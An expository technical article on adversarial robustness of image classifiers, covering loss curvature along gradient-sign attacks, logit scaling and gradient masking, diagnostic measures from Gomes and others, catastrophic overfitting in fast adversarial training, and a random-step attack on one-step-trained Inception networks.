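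Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how upward curvature shortens the distance to an error. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ to reach the level at which the label changes. With slope $k$ and second derivative $\nu > 0$, the quadratic curve reaches that level at

$$a = \frac{k}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{k^2}} - 1\right).$$

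If $k$ and $c$ are both 1, a straight line reaches the threshold at $a = 1$, while a curve with $\nu = 4$ reaches it at $a = 0.5$. Their theorem uses this expression to bound the smallest change that fools the classifier. In the lower bound, $k$ is the gradient's full length, and in the upper bound it is the gradient's component along the most curved direction. The two bounds are therefore equal when the gradient points along that direction. On CIFAR-10 in 2018, the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction was 0.43 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The loss should therefore curve more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one.

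Part of this alignment comes from the loss function itself. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on and replace negative ones with zero. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the pixels, so their second derivatives are zero within each piece. The cross-entropy still curves there, but it can only curve upward because it is a convex function of the logits. With two classes, it curves within a piece only along the gradient of the margin, which is parallel to the loss gradient. Any downward bend must come from the boundaries between pieces. An exact second derivative of the logits would miss those boundaries, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by comparing gradients a finite distance apart.

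### When the height guarantees an error

Slope and curvature describe how fast the loss rises, but an attacker needs the classifier to assign a wrong label. If the loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the label is correct, however many classes there are.

The upper threshold does depend on the number of classes, $K$. A loss above $\log K$ means that $p_y$ is less than $1/K$. The other $K-1$ classes then average more than $1/K$, so at least one of them has a higher probability than the true class. The threshold is 2.30 for 10 classes, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) draws a line at 2.30 on its histograms of MNIST loss to mark the attacks that certainly succeeded.

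Between the two thresholds, whether the predicted label is correct depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. If a ten-class network has a loss of 1.0, then $p_y = 0.37$. The predicted label is correct if the other nine classes have 0.07 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.60. With two classes, the thresholds coincide and the loss alone determines whether the label is correct. With 1,000 classes, the loss is not enough to determine this between 0.69 and 6.91, a range that can easily contain most of a curve. Plots for ImageNet in particular should therefore show the predicted labels or the margin next to the loss.

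### A linear model with a curved loss

The simplest model for checking these formulas is logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Its margin $m$ is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that FGSM is exact for this model. A step of $\varepsilon$ along the gradient sign lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the list of weights, and no other change within the budget lowers it more. In 2014 such a model misclassified 1.6% of clean MNIST 3s and 7s, and 99% of them after an FGSM step of 0.25.

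Take a model of this kind with 3,072 weights, each +0.05 or −0.05, and an image with a margin of 3. Then $\|w\|_1 = 3{,}072 \times 0.05 = 153.6$. The model gives the wrong class a probability of $1/(1 + e^3) = 0.0474$, and the clean loss is $\log(1 + e^{-3}) = 0.049$. The slope at the origin is the wrong class's probability times $\|w\|_1$:

$$0.0474 \times 153.6 = 7.3.$$

With $\varepsilon = 8/255 = 0.0314$ and no clipping, a straight line from the origin predicts a loss of $0.049 + 0.0314 \times 7.3 = 0.28$, which is low enough that the label would still be correct. The actual margin after the step is $3 - 0.0314 \times 153.6 = -1.82$, so the label is wrong and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{1.82}) = 1.97$. Although the model is linear, the loss rises about eight times as much as the straight line predicts.

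The curve bends because the slope grows with the probability of the wrong class. During the step, that probability rises from 0.05 to 0.86 and the slope rises from 7.3 to 132. The second derivative along the gradient sign is $p_y(1 - p_y)\|w\|_1^2$, about 1,066. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted loss from 0.28 to 0.80, which is still too low. The term improves the estimated point of misclassification more. The straight line reaches $\log 2$ at 22.6/255, the quadratic curve at 7.3/255, and the real loss at $3/153.6$, or 5.0/255.

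In a random sign direction, the margin changes with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2 = 0.087$, and the loss at 8/255 is typically between 0.045 and 0.053. Because the weights all have the same size, the ratio between the two slopes is 55, the maximum for this many pixels. To fool the model in a typical random direction, every pixel would have to change by about 1.1, which is more than the full range from black to white.

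### Multiplying the scores by ten

Multiplying both classes' scores by 10 doesn't change which class scores higher on any image, so the model's decisions stay the same. The margin at the clean image becomes 30 and $\|w\|_1$ becomes 1,536.

| Displacement along the gradient sign | Original margin | Original loss | Loss with scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.049 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2/255 | 1.80 | 0.15 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
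| 4/255 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.003 |
| 5/255 | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6/255 | −0.61 | 1.05 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | −1.82 | 1.97 | 18.2 |

The slope at the origin drops from 7.3 to about $10^{-10}$, because the probability of the wrong class is now $e^{-30}$. The height at $\varepsilon$ rises from 1.97 to 18.2. The second model would therefore seem far safer if judged by slope and far more fragile if judged by height, even though the smallest step that fools the model is 5.0/255 in both cases.

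Dividing the original scores by 10 gives another curve, with a slope of 6.5 and a height of 0.79. This curve is almost straight, since a straight line from the origin with the same slope would reach a height of 0.76. The slope peaks at 14.3 when the original scores are multiplied by 0.43, and falls at smaller and larger scales.

Dividing curvature by slope doesn't solve the problem either. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, proposed this ratio because it stays the same when a function is multiplied by a constant. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) also argues that high curvature is acceptable in a classifier if its relative curvature is low. But multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't multiply the loss by the same constant, so the ratio can still change. In the logistic example, the ratio along the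 gradient sign is $p_y\|w\|_1$, which rises from 146 to 1,536 when the scores grow tenfold.

Very large scores can also defeat the attack itself. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

so it shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter to FGSM or PGD, which use only the signs. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify underflow and rounding as the main reasons why it matters on a computer. Underflow turns a number into zero when it is too small to represent. The probability of a wrong class disappears this way once the true class leads it by about 16.6 logits in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. Rounding can do damage earlier. In 32-bit arithmetic $p_y$ becomes exactly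 1 at a lead of about 17, which deletes the first term of the gradient and leaves the others. The computed gradient is then nonzero but may point the wrong way.

If the scores in the logistic example are multiplied by 100, the lead becomes 300 and the gradient computed in 32-bit arithmetic is exactly zero. FGSM then fails, although a step of 5/255 would still fool the model.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. They divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted classes, and PGD became much more effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a milder case, in which the defence alters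 the cross-entropy loss during training. The resulting gradient masking was hard to detect until the attack rescaled the logits. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that language classifiers with badly scaled confidence, whether by accident or design, also looked more robust than they were.

Ordinary training can change the scale of a network's scores. In 2018, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their networks' test error kept falling throughout training, while the cross-entropy on the same test images began to rise after about 40 passes through the data. The average rise in loss under attack followed the cross-entropy. Two copies of a network saved at different times can therefore have different loss curves partly because their scores differ in scale.

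### Comparing models fairly

Slopes and heights are comparable between models only after controlling for the scale of the scores. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give a related warning in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They write that a linear classifier with larger input gradients than a neural network is not necessarily more vulnerable.

A margin curve doesn't saturate, but its height still depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing each curve by its value at the clean image removes that dependence. Both versions of the logistic model then start at 1, cross zero at 5/255 and reach −0.61 at 8/255.

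Croce and Hein built a similar correction into an attack. Their difference-of-logits-ratio loss divides the negative margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss. In their 2020 tests on 43 defended models, the plain margin did up to 21 percentage points worse than this ratio and never more than 5 points better. A plot of the ratio needs careful interpretation because the denominator also changes along the curve, so a bend may come from the third-largest logit.

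One can still plot cross-entropy after rescaling the logits. Yu, Xu and colleagues multiply them by $t/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest logits and $t$ is a constant chosen to keep numerical error small. In 2025, their attack with this change beat those using plain cross-entropy, the margin or the difference-of-logits ratio on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack recomputes $\Delta$ at each step, but a plot needs a single $\Delta$, computed at the clean image, because otherwise every point would have the same rescaled gap and the curve would lose its shape. With $t = 1$, both versions of the logistic model give the same curve, from 0.31 at the origin to 1.04 at 8/255.

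That method gives every image its own scale, which hides real differences in confidence between images. Dividing all of a network's logits by a single calibrated temperature preserves those differences. One can choose the temperature that minimises the average cross-entropy on clean images that the network didn't see in training. Multiplying the logits by 10 also multiplies the best temperature by 10, so the calibrated curves stay the same. Raina and colleagues recommend temperature scaling as a routine part of robustness tests because it exposed the false gains in their experiments. However, one temperature can't suit every image, and a few with very large margins may still saturate.

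The measure least affected by scale is the distance to misclassification, the smallest displacement that makes the predicted label wrong. For a linear two-class model, Franceschi and colleagues show that this distance is exactly the margin divided by $\|w\|_1$. For a network, one can read the first crossing along the gradient sign from the plot and report the median over many images, counting images that never cross as beyond the plotted range. This crossing is only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the network, because another direction may reach the boundary sooner.

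## Reading the shape of the curve for attack strength

Two loss curves can reach the same value at $\varepsilon$ but have different shapes, and the shape affects which attacks succeed. In 2022 Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways and described three shapes.

In an undefended network, the average loss rises fast and stays high. A full FGSM step usually ends where the loss is high, and PGD is an even stronger attack. One undefended ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), classified 3% of images correctly under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and none under PGD.

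In a robust network, the loss rises slowly and not very far, so FGSM and PGD end up at similar points and both fail on many images. A PGD-trained network kept 35% accuracy under FGSM and 29.5% under PGD, so PGD's extra steps lowered accuracy by only another 5.5 percentage points.

When gradients are masked, the loss climbs sharply close to the clean image and then drops. FGSM steps over the peak and lands where the loss is low. PGD takes shorter steps, so it can change direction before the loss falls. One FGSM-trained network with masked gradients had 73% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

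These curves are averages, and single images can behave differently. After 100 epochs, an ordinary ResNet-18 still classified 43% of images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD, although Gomes had expected any attack that follows the gradient of an undefended network to succeed. For those images, the FGSM curve either hadn't reached an error by 8/255 or had passed through one and returned to the correct class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2018 with a budget of 4/255, where an ordinary network scored 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After they trained it further on adversarial examples, the scores were 61.0% and 56.9%, so FGSM was nearly as strong as PGD only on the more robust network.

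The slope at the origin describes only the beginning of the attack step, so a steep slope does not guarantee a strong attack. In Gomes's results, the masked network had an average gradient norm of 0.397 and the PGD-trained network 0.020, so the masked network's loss started to rise about 20 times as steeply. FGSM still did far worse against the masked network, because the loss had fallen again by the end of the step.

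The ratios of these gradient norms between networks are more reliable than their absolute values. With a norm of 0.020, a linear loss could rise by at most 0.035 over the whole budget, which is hard to reconcile with FGSM cutting the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 66% to 35%. Gomes's code may have divided the gradients by a constant such as the batch size.

In 2020 Vivek and Babu tracked the curve during FGSM training. After 4,000 training steps, FGSM and PGD examples at 8/255 had nearly the same average loss. After 60,000 steps, the FGSM examples had a much lower loss than the PGD ones, and the average loss no longer rose steadily with the size of the FGSM step. In a PGD-trained network it rose steadily to the end. It is therefore reasonable to require a steady rise from a robust network, but a steady rise doesn't establish robustness, because ordinary networks usually have it too.

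### Numbers in place of the eye

Judging dozens of networks by eye is slow, and people may disagree about what counts as a sharp peak, so several papers have proposed numerical measures. Below, $g(x)$ is the loss gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, and each measure is an average over many images.

The measure that needs the least compute is the gradient norm, $\|g(x)\|_2$, which takes one gradient per image. It doesn't describe the loss farther from the image, and it changes when the network's scores are rescaled.

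Gomes also measured the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations of the same image:

$$\cos(\delta_F, \delta_P) = \frac{\delta_F \cdot \delta_P}{\|\delta_F\|_2\,\|\delta_P\|_2}.$$

If both attacks change every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ and move a fraction $q$ of the pixels in the same direction, the cosine is $2q - 1$. A cosine of 0.72 then means they agree on 86% of pixels, and a cosine of 0.067 means they agree on 53%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

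This measure needs a full PGD run (Gomes used ten steps of $\varepsilon/4$), and it is misleading if that run fails. Sriramanan and colleagues explain that PGD can fail when the initial gradient points towards a class whose boundary lies outside the budget, while another class's boundary lies inside it. PGD may then keep climbing in the wrong direction until its steps run out. In that case, FGSM and PGD would agree closely, and both would miss the adversarial example.

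The similarity of successive PGD perturbations, which Gomes calls PGD collinearity, comes from the same run without any need for FGSM:

$$\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\cos\left(p^{(i)}, p^{(i+1)}\right),$$

where $I$ is the number of steps. Gomes describes $p^{(i)}$ as the perturbation returned at step $i$, which could mean either the single step or the total so far. The scores go as low as 0.04, which suggests single steps. Even if the second step were perpendicular to the first, the totals after one and two steps would have a cosine of 0.71. The result depends on the step size, since the gradient has less room to turn during a short step. An attack that moves steadily in a poor direction also scores well.

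The linearization error compares a logit with its straight-line prediction. Let $z$ be the logit of the predicted class, $x'$ the displaced image and $\hat z(x') = z(x) + \nabla z(x)\cdot(x'-x)$. The error is

$$\frac{|\hat z(x') - z(x')|}{|z(x')|}.$$

Computing this error takes one gradient and one extra run of the network, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. However, it leaves out the other classes' logits, and Gomes's definition doesn't specify the direction of the displacement. The error also becomes very large when $z(x')$ is close to zero, which may be why the masked network's error was 3.4 at 8/255 and 148.5 at 16/255.

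Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by comparing gradients at two points a distance $h$ apart:

$$\frac{\|g(x + h u) - g(x)\|_2}{h}, \qquad u = \frac{s}{\|s\|_2},$$

where $s$ is the gradient-sign direction. This takes two gradients and covers one direction at one distance, so a peak narrower than $h$ can go undetected. The choice of $h$ matters a good deal. They set $h = 1.5$ for CIFAR-10, which moves each pixel by $1.5/\sqrt{3{,}072} = 0.027$. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about 7/255, most of the usual budget. The paper puts its pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, where the same step would be about a fortieth of one grey level. Since the aim was to capture variation on a larger scale than the exact second derivative does, the 0-to-1 reading seems more likely.

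Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead looked for the worst departure from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta, y) - L(x, y) - \delta\cdot g(x)\right|.$$

They call this the local linearity measure, although a larger value means a less linear loss. It gives an upper limit on the loss that any attack within the budget can reach:

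$$L(x+\delta, y) \le L(x, y) + \varepsilon\|g(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

If the right-hand side is below $\log 2$, no attack within the budget can change a correct label. This guarantee requires the exact value of $\gamma$. Qin and colleagues estimated it with a 50-step search, which can miss the worst point and underestimate $\gamma$, so in practice the bound is only a diagnostic, and it takes a lot of compute.

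Local gradient consistency is much cheaper. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, defined it (under the name "gradient alignment") as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\cos\left(g(x),\, g(x+\eta)\right)\right],$$

where each entry of $\eta$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. It takes two gradients for each draw of $\eta$. It is 1 when the gradient keeps its direction throughout the budget, and near 0 when the gradients at the two points are almost perpendicular. Because $\eta$ is random, it could overlook a bend that occurs only along the adversarial direction.

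For the logistic model with 3,072 weights, the loss after a step of 8/255 was 1.97, while the straight line predicted 0.28, so $\gamma$ is 1.69. Multiplying the scores by ten raises $\gamma$ to 18.2 without changing any decision. Local gradient consistency is 1 in both versions, because the gradient changes length but never direction. FGSM is the best possible attack on this model, so a large $\gamma$ or curvature doesn't always mean that FGSM will fail. A change in the gradient's direction is a more specific sign that FGSM may fail.

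### Do the measures work?

Gomes computed the gradient norm, the FGSM–PGD cosine, the similarity of successive PGD steps and the linearization error for 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows results for ten of these networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published defences.

| Network in Gomes's test | FGSM accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD cosine | Successive PGD steps | Linearization error |
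|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.254 | 0.291 | 0.169 | 5.35 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 3.85 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-28 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.206 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 4.03 |
| PGD-trained at 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.020 | 0.719 | 0.586 | 0.43 |
| FGSM-trained at 8/255, healthy | 33.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 0.024 | 0.696 | 0.558 | 0.30 |
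| FGSM-trained at 8/255, masked | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.397 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 3.37 |
| FGSM-trained at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.742 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 11.28 |
| Gradient clipping in training | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.101 | 0.121 | 0.057 | 4.63 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.022 | 0.447 | 0.295 | 2.97 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.021 | 0.481 | 0.309 | 2.01 |

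Gomes preferred the two cosines, because they correlated well with the drop in accuracy from FGSM to stronger attacks. A cut at 0.5 on the FGSM–PGD cosine divides the 25 networks cleanly. Below it are the six that Gomes judged to be masking their gradients and the three ordinary ones. The other 16 all score 0.58 or more. The similarity of successive steps and the linearization error give the same split with suitable cuts. The gradient norm doesn't, because Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter have norms as small as the PGD-trained network's. (These cuts come from the same data they divide, so new networks may not fall so neatly on either side.)

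None of these measures separates the masked networks from the ordinary ones. The ordinary networks trained for 100 epochs score 0.064 and 0.073 on the FGSM–PGD cosine, and the masked network scores 0.067. The drop in accuracy from FGSM to PGD is also similar, at 43 points for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 42.5 for the network trained with gradient clipping. A low cosine means that the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts how the loss changes across the rest of the perturbation budget, which can happen with or without a defence. Determining whether a network is robust requires measuring its accuracy under a strong attack.

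A high cosine doesn't prove robustness either. One of Gomes's networks, trained with a penalty on the derivatives of its logits, had a cosine of 0.674 and kept 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a published defence with a cosine of 0.676 kept 57%.

Adversarial Interpolation is the best example of why the cosine is worth computing. Its accuracy was 76% under FGSM and 73.5% under PGD, a small gap, as expected of a robust network. It was 73% under SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. AutoAttack then cut it to 39%. The cosine of 0.447 was a warning sign that was missing from the accuracies under the simpler attacks, though nobody could have predicted the size of the drop from such a middling score.

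The measures should also use images that the network hasn't seen in training. On training images, Adversarial Interpolation had the lowest linearization error of all 25 networks, 0.014, compared with 2.97 on test images. AutoAttack still reduced the network's accuracy on those training images from 100% to 60.5%.

Nearly all of Gomes's accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test images and a margin of error of about ±7 points near 50%. The measures themselves use 5,000 images per network. Most training methods are represented by a single network, and Gomes warns that the same defence can score differently on another architecture, so a score has to be compared with that of a robust network of the same design. The manuscript is an unfinished draft that still contains the author's notes. In one, Gomes doubts part of the argument for comparing one-step with many-step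 attacks.

Experiments that change the geometry directly give firmer evidence that it matters. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-18 with 0.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and trained it further with a penalty on curvature. This raised its accuracy to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Most of the gain was real, since a network trained this way still had 33.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in Gomes's 2022 test.

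In 2019, Qin and colleagues trained networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps of PGD. After training with one or two steps, $\gamma$ was around 10 and accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0%. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. When they replaced adversarial training with a penalty on $\gamma$, two steps were enough to reach 44.5% accuracy. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion made two-step PGD training work at the same budget with steps of $\varepsilon/2$ and a different training schedule.

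### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the FGSM-trained networks in the table used the same training recipe. One behaved much like the PGD-trained network, but the other ended up with 73% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. During one-step adversarial training, accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses while accuracy under FGSM jumps.

In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the event in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Until about epoch 23, average PGD loss never exceeded average FGSM loss by more than 5%. Then, within an epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and local gradient consistency dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes the problem as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training.

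In catastrophic overfitting, the loss plot changes from the slow rise of a robust network to the sharp peak of a masked one. Early in training the curve is nearly straight within the budget, so the FGSM example at $\varepsilon$ is close to the worst point, and lowering the loss there lowers the whole curve. But FGSM training evaluates the loss only at $\varepsilon$, so the network can also lower it there by bending the end of the curve down while the loss at smaller perturbations rises. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the failure to this reliance on full-sized perturbations, and *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives a similar account. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that one-step training permits a degenerate solution of this kind.

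If that account is right, a smaller FGSM step should fool a collapsed network more often than a full-size step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports this reversal. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the distorted region on a plot of the decision boundary.

However, full-sized perturbations can't be the whole cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with PGD but pushed the final change of every pixel out to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Even with no smaller perturbations in training, these networks reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training and 0% for FGSM training. PGD did better than FGSM because it took several steps to choose the direction.

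The same paper explains why adding random noise before the FGSM step often prevents the collapse, but only up to a point. An earlier explanation was that the noise makes the training examples more varied. The paper shows that it also shortens the perturbation, and a shorter step stays within the range where the loss is still nearly linear. With the recommended settings at 8/255, the average length is about that of a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that shorter step gave 45.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with noise, while the full step gave 36.4%, even though all three runs stopped at their best point. The noise raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy was zero again.

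A very small network helps show how the bend forms. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single layer of four filters, and it collapsed in the same way as the ResNet. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised local gradient consistency from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters that caused the collapse, so they added a penalty on low consistency to the training loss instead. This prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower. In results published in 2026, the method scored 48.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and several newer one-step methods reached about 50%.

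Gomes's network trained at 16/255 classified 71% of clean images correctly but 88.5% of the FGSM examples made with that budget, so the attack had apparently made the images easier to classify. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare this effect to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to associate with a class. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry a trace of that label, which the network can learn to recognise. One of their networks, trained at 16/255 with random noise before each step, finished with 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

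The trace must be faint, because the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) had proposed a related explanation, that the network starts to rely on shortcuts tied to a few large weights. Both explanations fit the four-filter network, where one oversized filter caused most of the damage.

### Catching the collapse in time

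Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints every 100 batches, whereas earlier work had mostly measured once per epoch. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. More frequent measurements showed that the cosine began to fall 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy did, so it gives some warning, but only if it is measured several times per epoch.

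The network collapsed on some images before others. About 16% of the images that it had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these early failures tended to have small margins on the clean image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* found in 2022 that training on images with large gradient norms makes the collapse happen sooner. The images with small margins may often be the ones with large gradient norms, since the loss gradient grows as the probability of a wrong class rises.

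Pan explains the collapse in terms of the weights. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%, but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back. This agrees with the explanation based on the curve, because the training loss depends on one point per image and the damage occurs elsewhere. Pan acknowledges that the theory is informal.

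As a remedy, the same paper resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs of the underlying method collapsed without the reset, compared with none of four with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Because there were only four of them, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse with the reset could still be as high as 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average deteriorates along with the weights.

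One-step training doesn't always lead to collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a pretrained image model stayed stable under FGSM training at budgets well above 8/255 when only a small part of it was trainable. A network trained from scratch on the same photographs collapsed at 8/255. The two networks had different architectures, so pretraining may not fully explain the difference.

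Accuracy under a weak attack is a poor way to monitor robustness. When Pan tested a collapsing network with three PGD steps of 2/255, its accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, although ten steps defeated it. The length of a perturbation can be more informative than whether it fools the network. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) uses an attack that averages the sign vectors from successive steps, so the perturbation is long when the steps point the same way and short when they cancel. Shrinking perturbations from a two-step version revealed the collapse, even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of images. Ten-step PGD can also miss a collapse. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high accuracy under it on the held-out images after losing its robustness on the test set.

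## Checking the plot against stronger attacks

A loss plot can suggest why an attack succeeds or fails, and running other attacks can test that explanation. If the loss peaks halfway to $\varepsilon$ and then drops, an attack with shorter steps should fool the model on images where FGSM fails. If the surface has many small peaks, restarting the attack from other points should help. If the loss really is low everywhere within the budget, changing the attack should make little difference.

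### A steep gradient that misleads

In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues studied such a case, an Inception v3 ImageNet network that other researchers had trained on one-step adversarial examples with budgets of up to 16/256. The one-step attack was a variant of FGSM that lowers the loss for the least likely class instead of raising the loss for the true class. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of the one-step examples made on it, compared with 22.0% of clean images, so the attack had little effect. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 69.6% of the one-step examples made on it.

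The average gradient norm at the clean images rose from 0.10 in the ordinary network to 0.17 in the trained one, so the loss had not simply become flat around them. The cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. On 1,000 images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss of a multi-step attack on the ordinary network but only 7% on the trained one. (In the paper, the attack gets "within 19%" of the best loss, but the lower figure is treated as worse, so these must be shares of that loss.) In the trained network, the loss surface bent sharply close to the clean image, and the gradient there poorly predicted the surface's shape farther out.

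If the gradient misleads only near the clean image, an attacker should do better by moving away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore spent part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random sign vector $r$ and the rest on one gradient step from the new point:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, r, \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)).$$

This is the FGSM form, and the least-likely-class version changes only the loss in the second step. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$, the random signs in the first step use half of the budget. The table gives error rates from 2017 for two ordinary networks and their one-step-trained versions, at a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the error rates on one-step examples made on whichever other network worked best as the surrogate.

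| Network | Clean error (%) | One step (%) | Random first step (%) | Two gradient steps (%) | Transferred, one step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 43.8 |
| Inception v3, one-step-trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 | 38.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step-trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 31.0 |

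For the trained Inception v3, adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%, which was also higher than the error from two gradient steps. The gradient at the clean image was therefore a worse guide for the first step than a random direction. One-step examples made on each of four other networks gave an error of about 36%, so an attacker without access to the trained network did better than one who took a single step using its gradient.

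A random first step also helped the attack against ordinary networks, by 10 points for Inception v3 and 6 for Inception ResNet v2. A gain of that size is therefore not a sign of masking, but the 38-point gain for the adversarially trained Inception v3 is far larger.

The trained network was also a poor surrogate. Its one-step examples gave the ordinary Inception ResNet v2 an error of 30.8%, compared with 38.0% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. Adding the random first step made the attack much stronger on the trained network itself but removed most of its transfer, lowering the error on Inception ResNet v2 from 30.8% to 23.0%, not far above the 19.6% error on clean images. For examples from the ordinary Inception v3, the random step lowered the error only from 38.0% to 35.7%.

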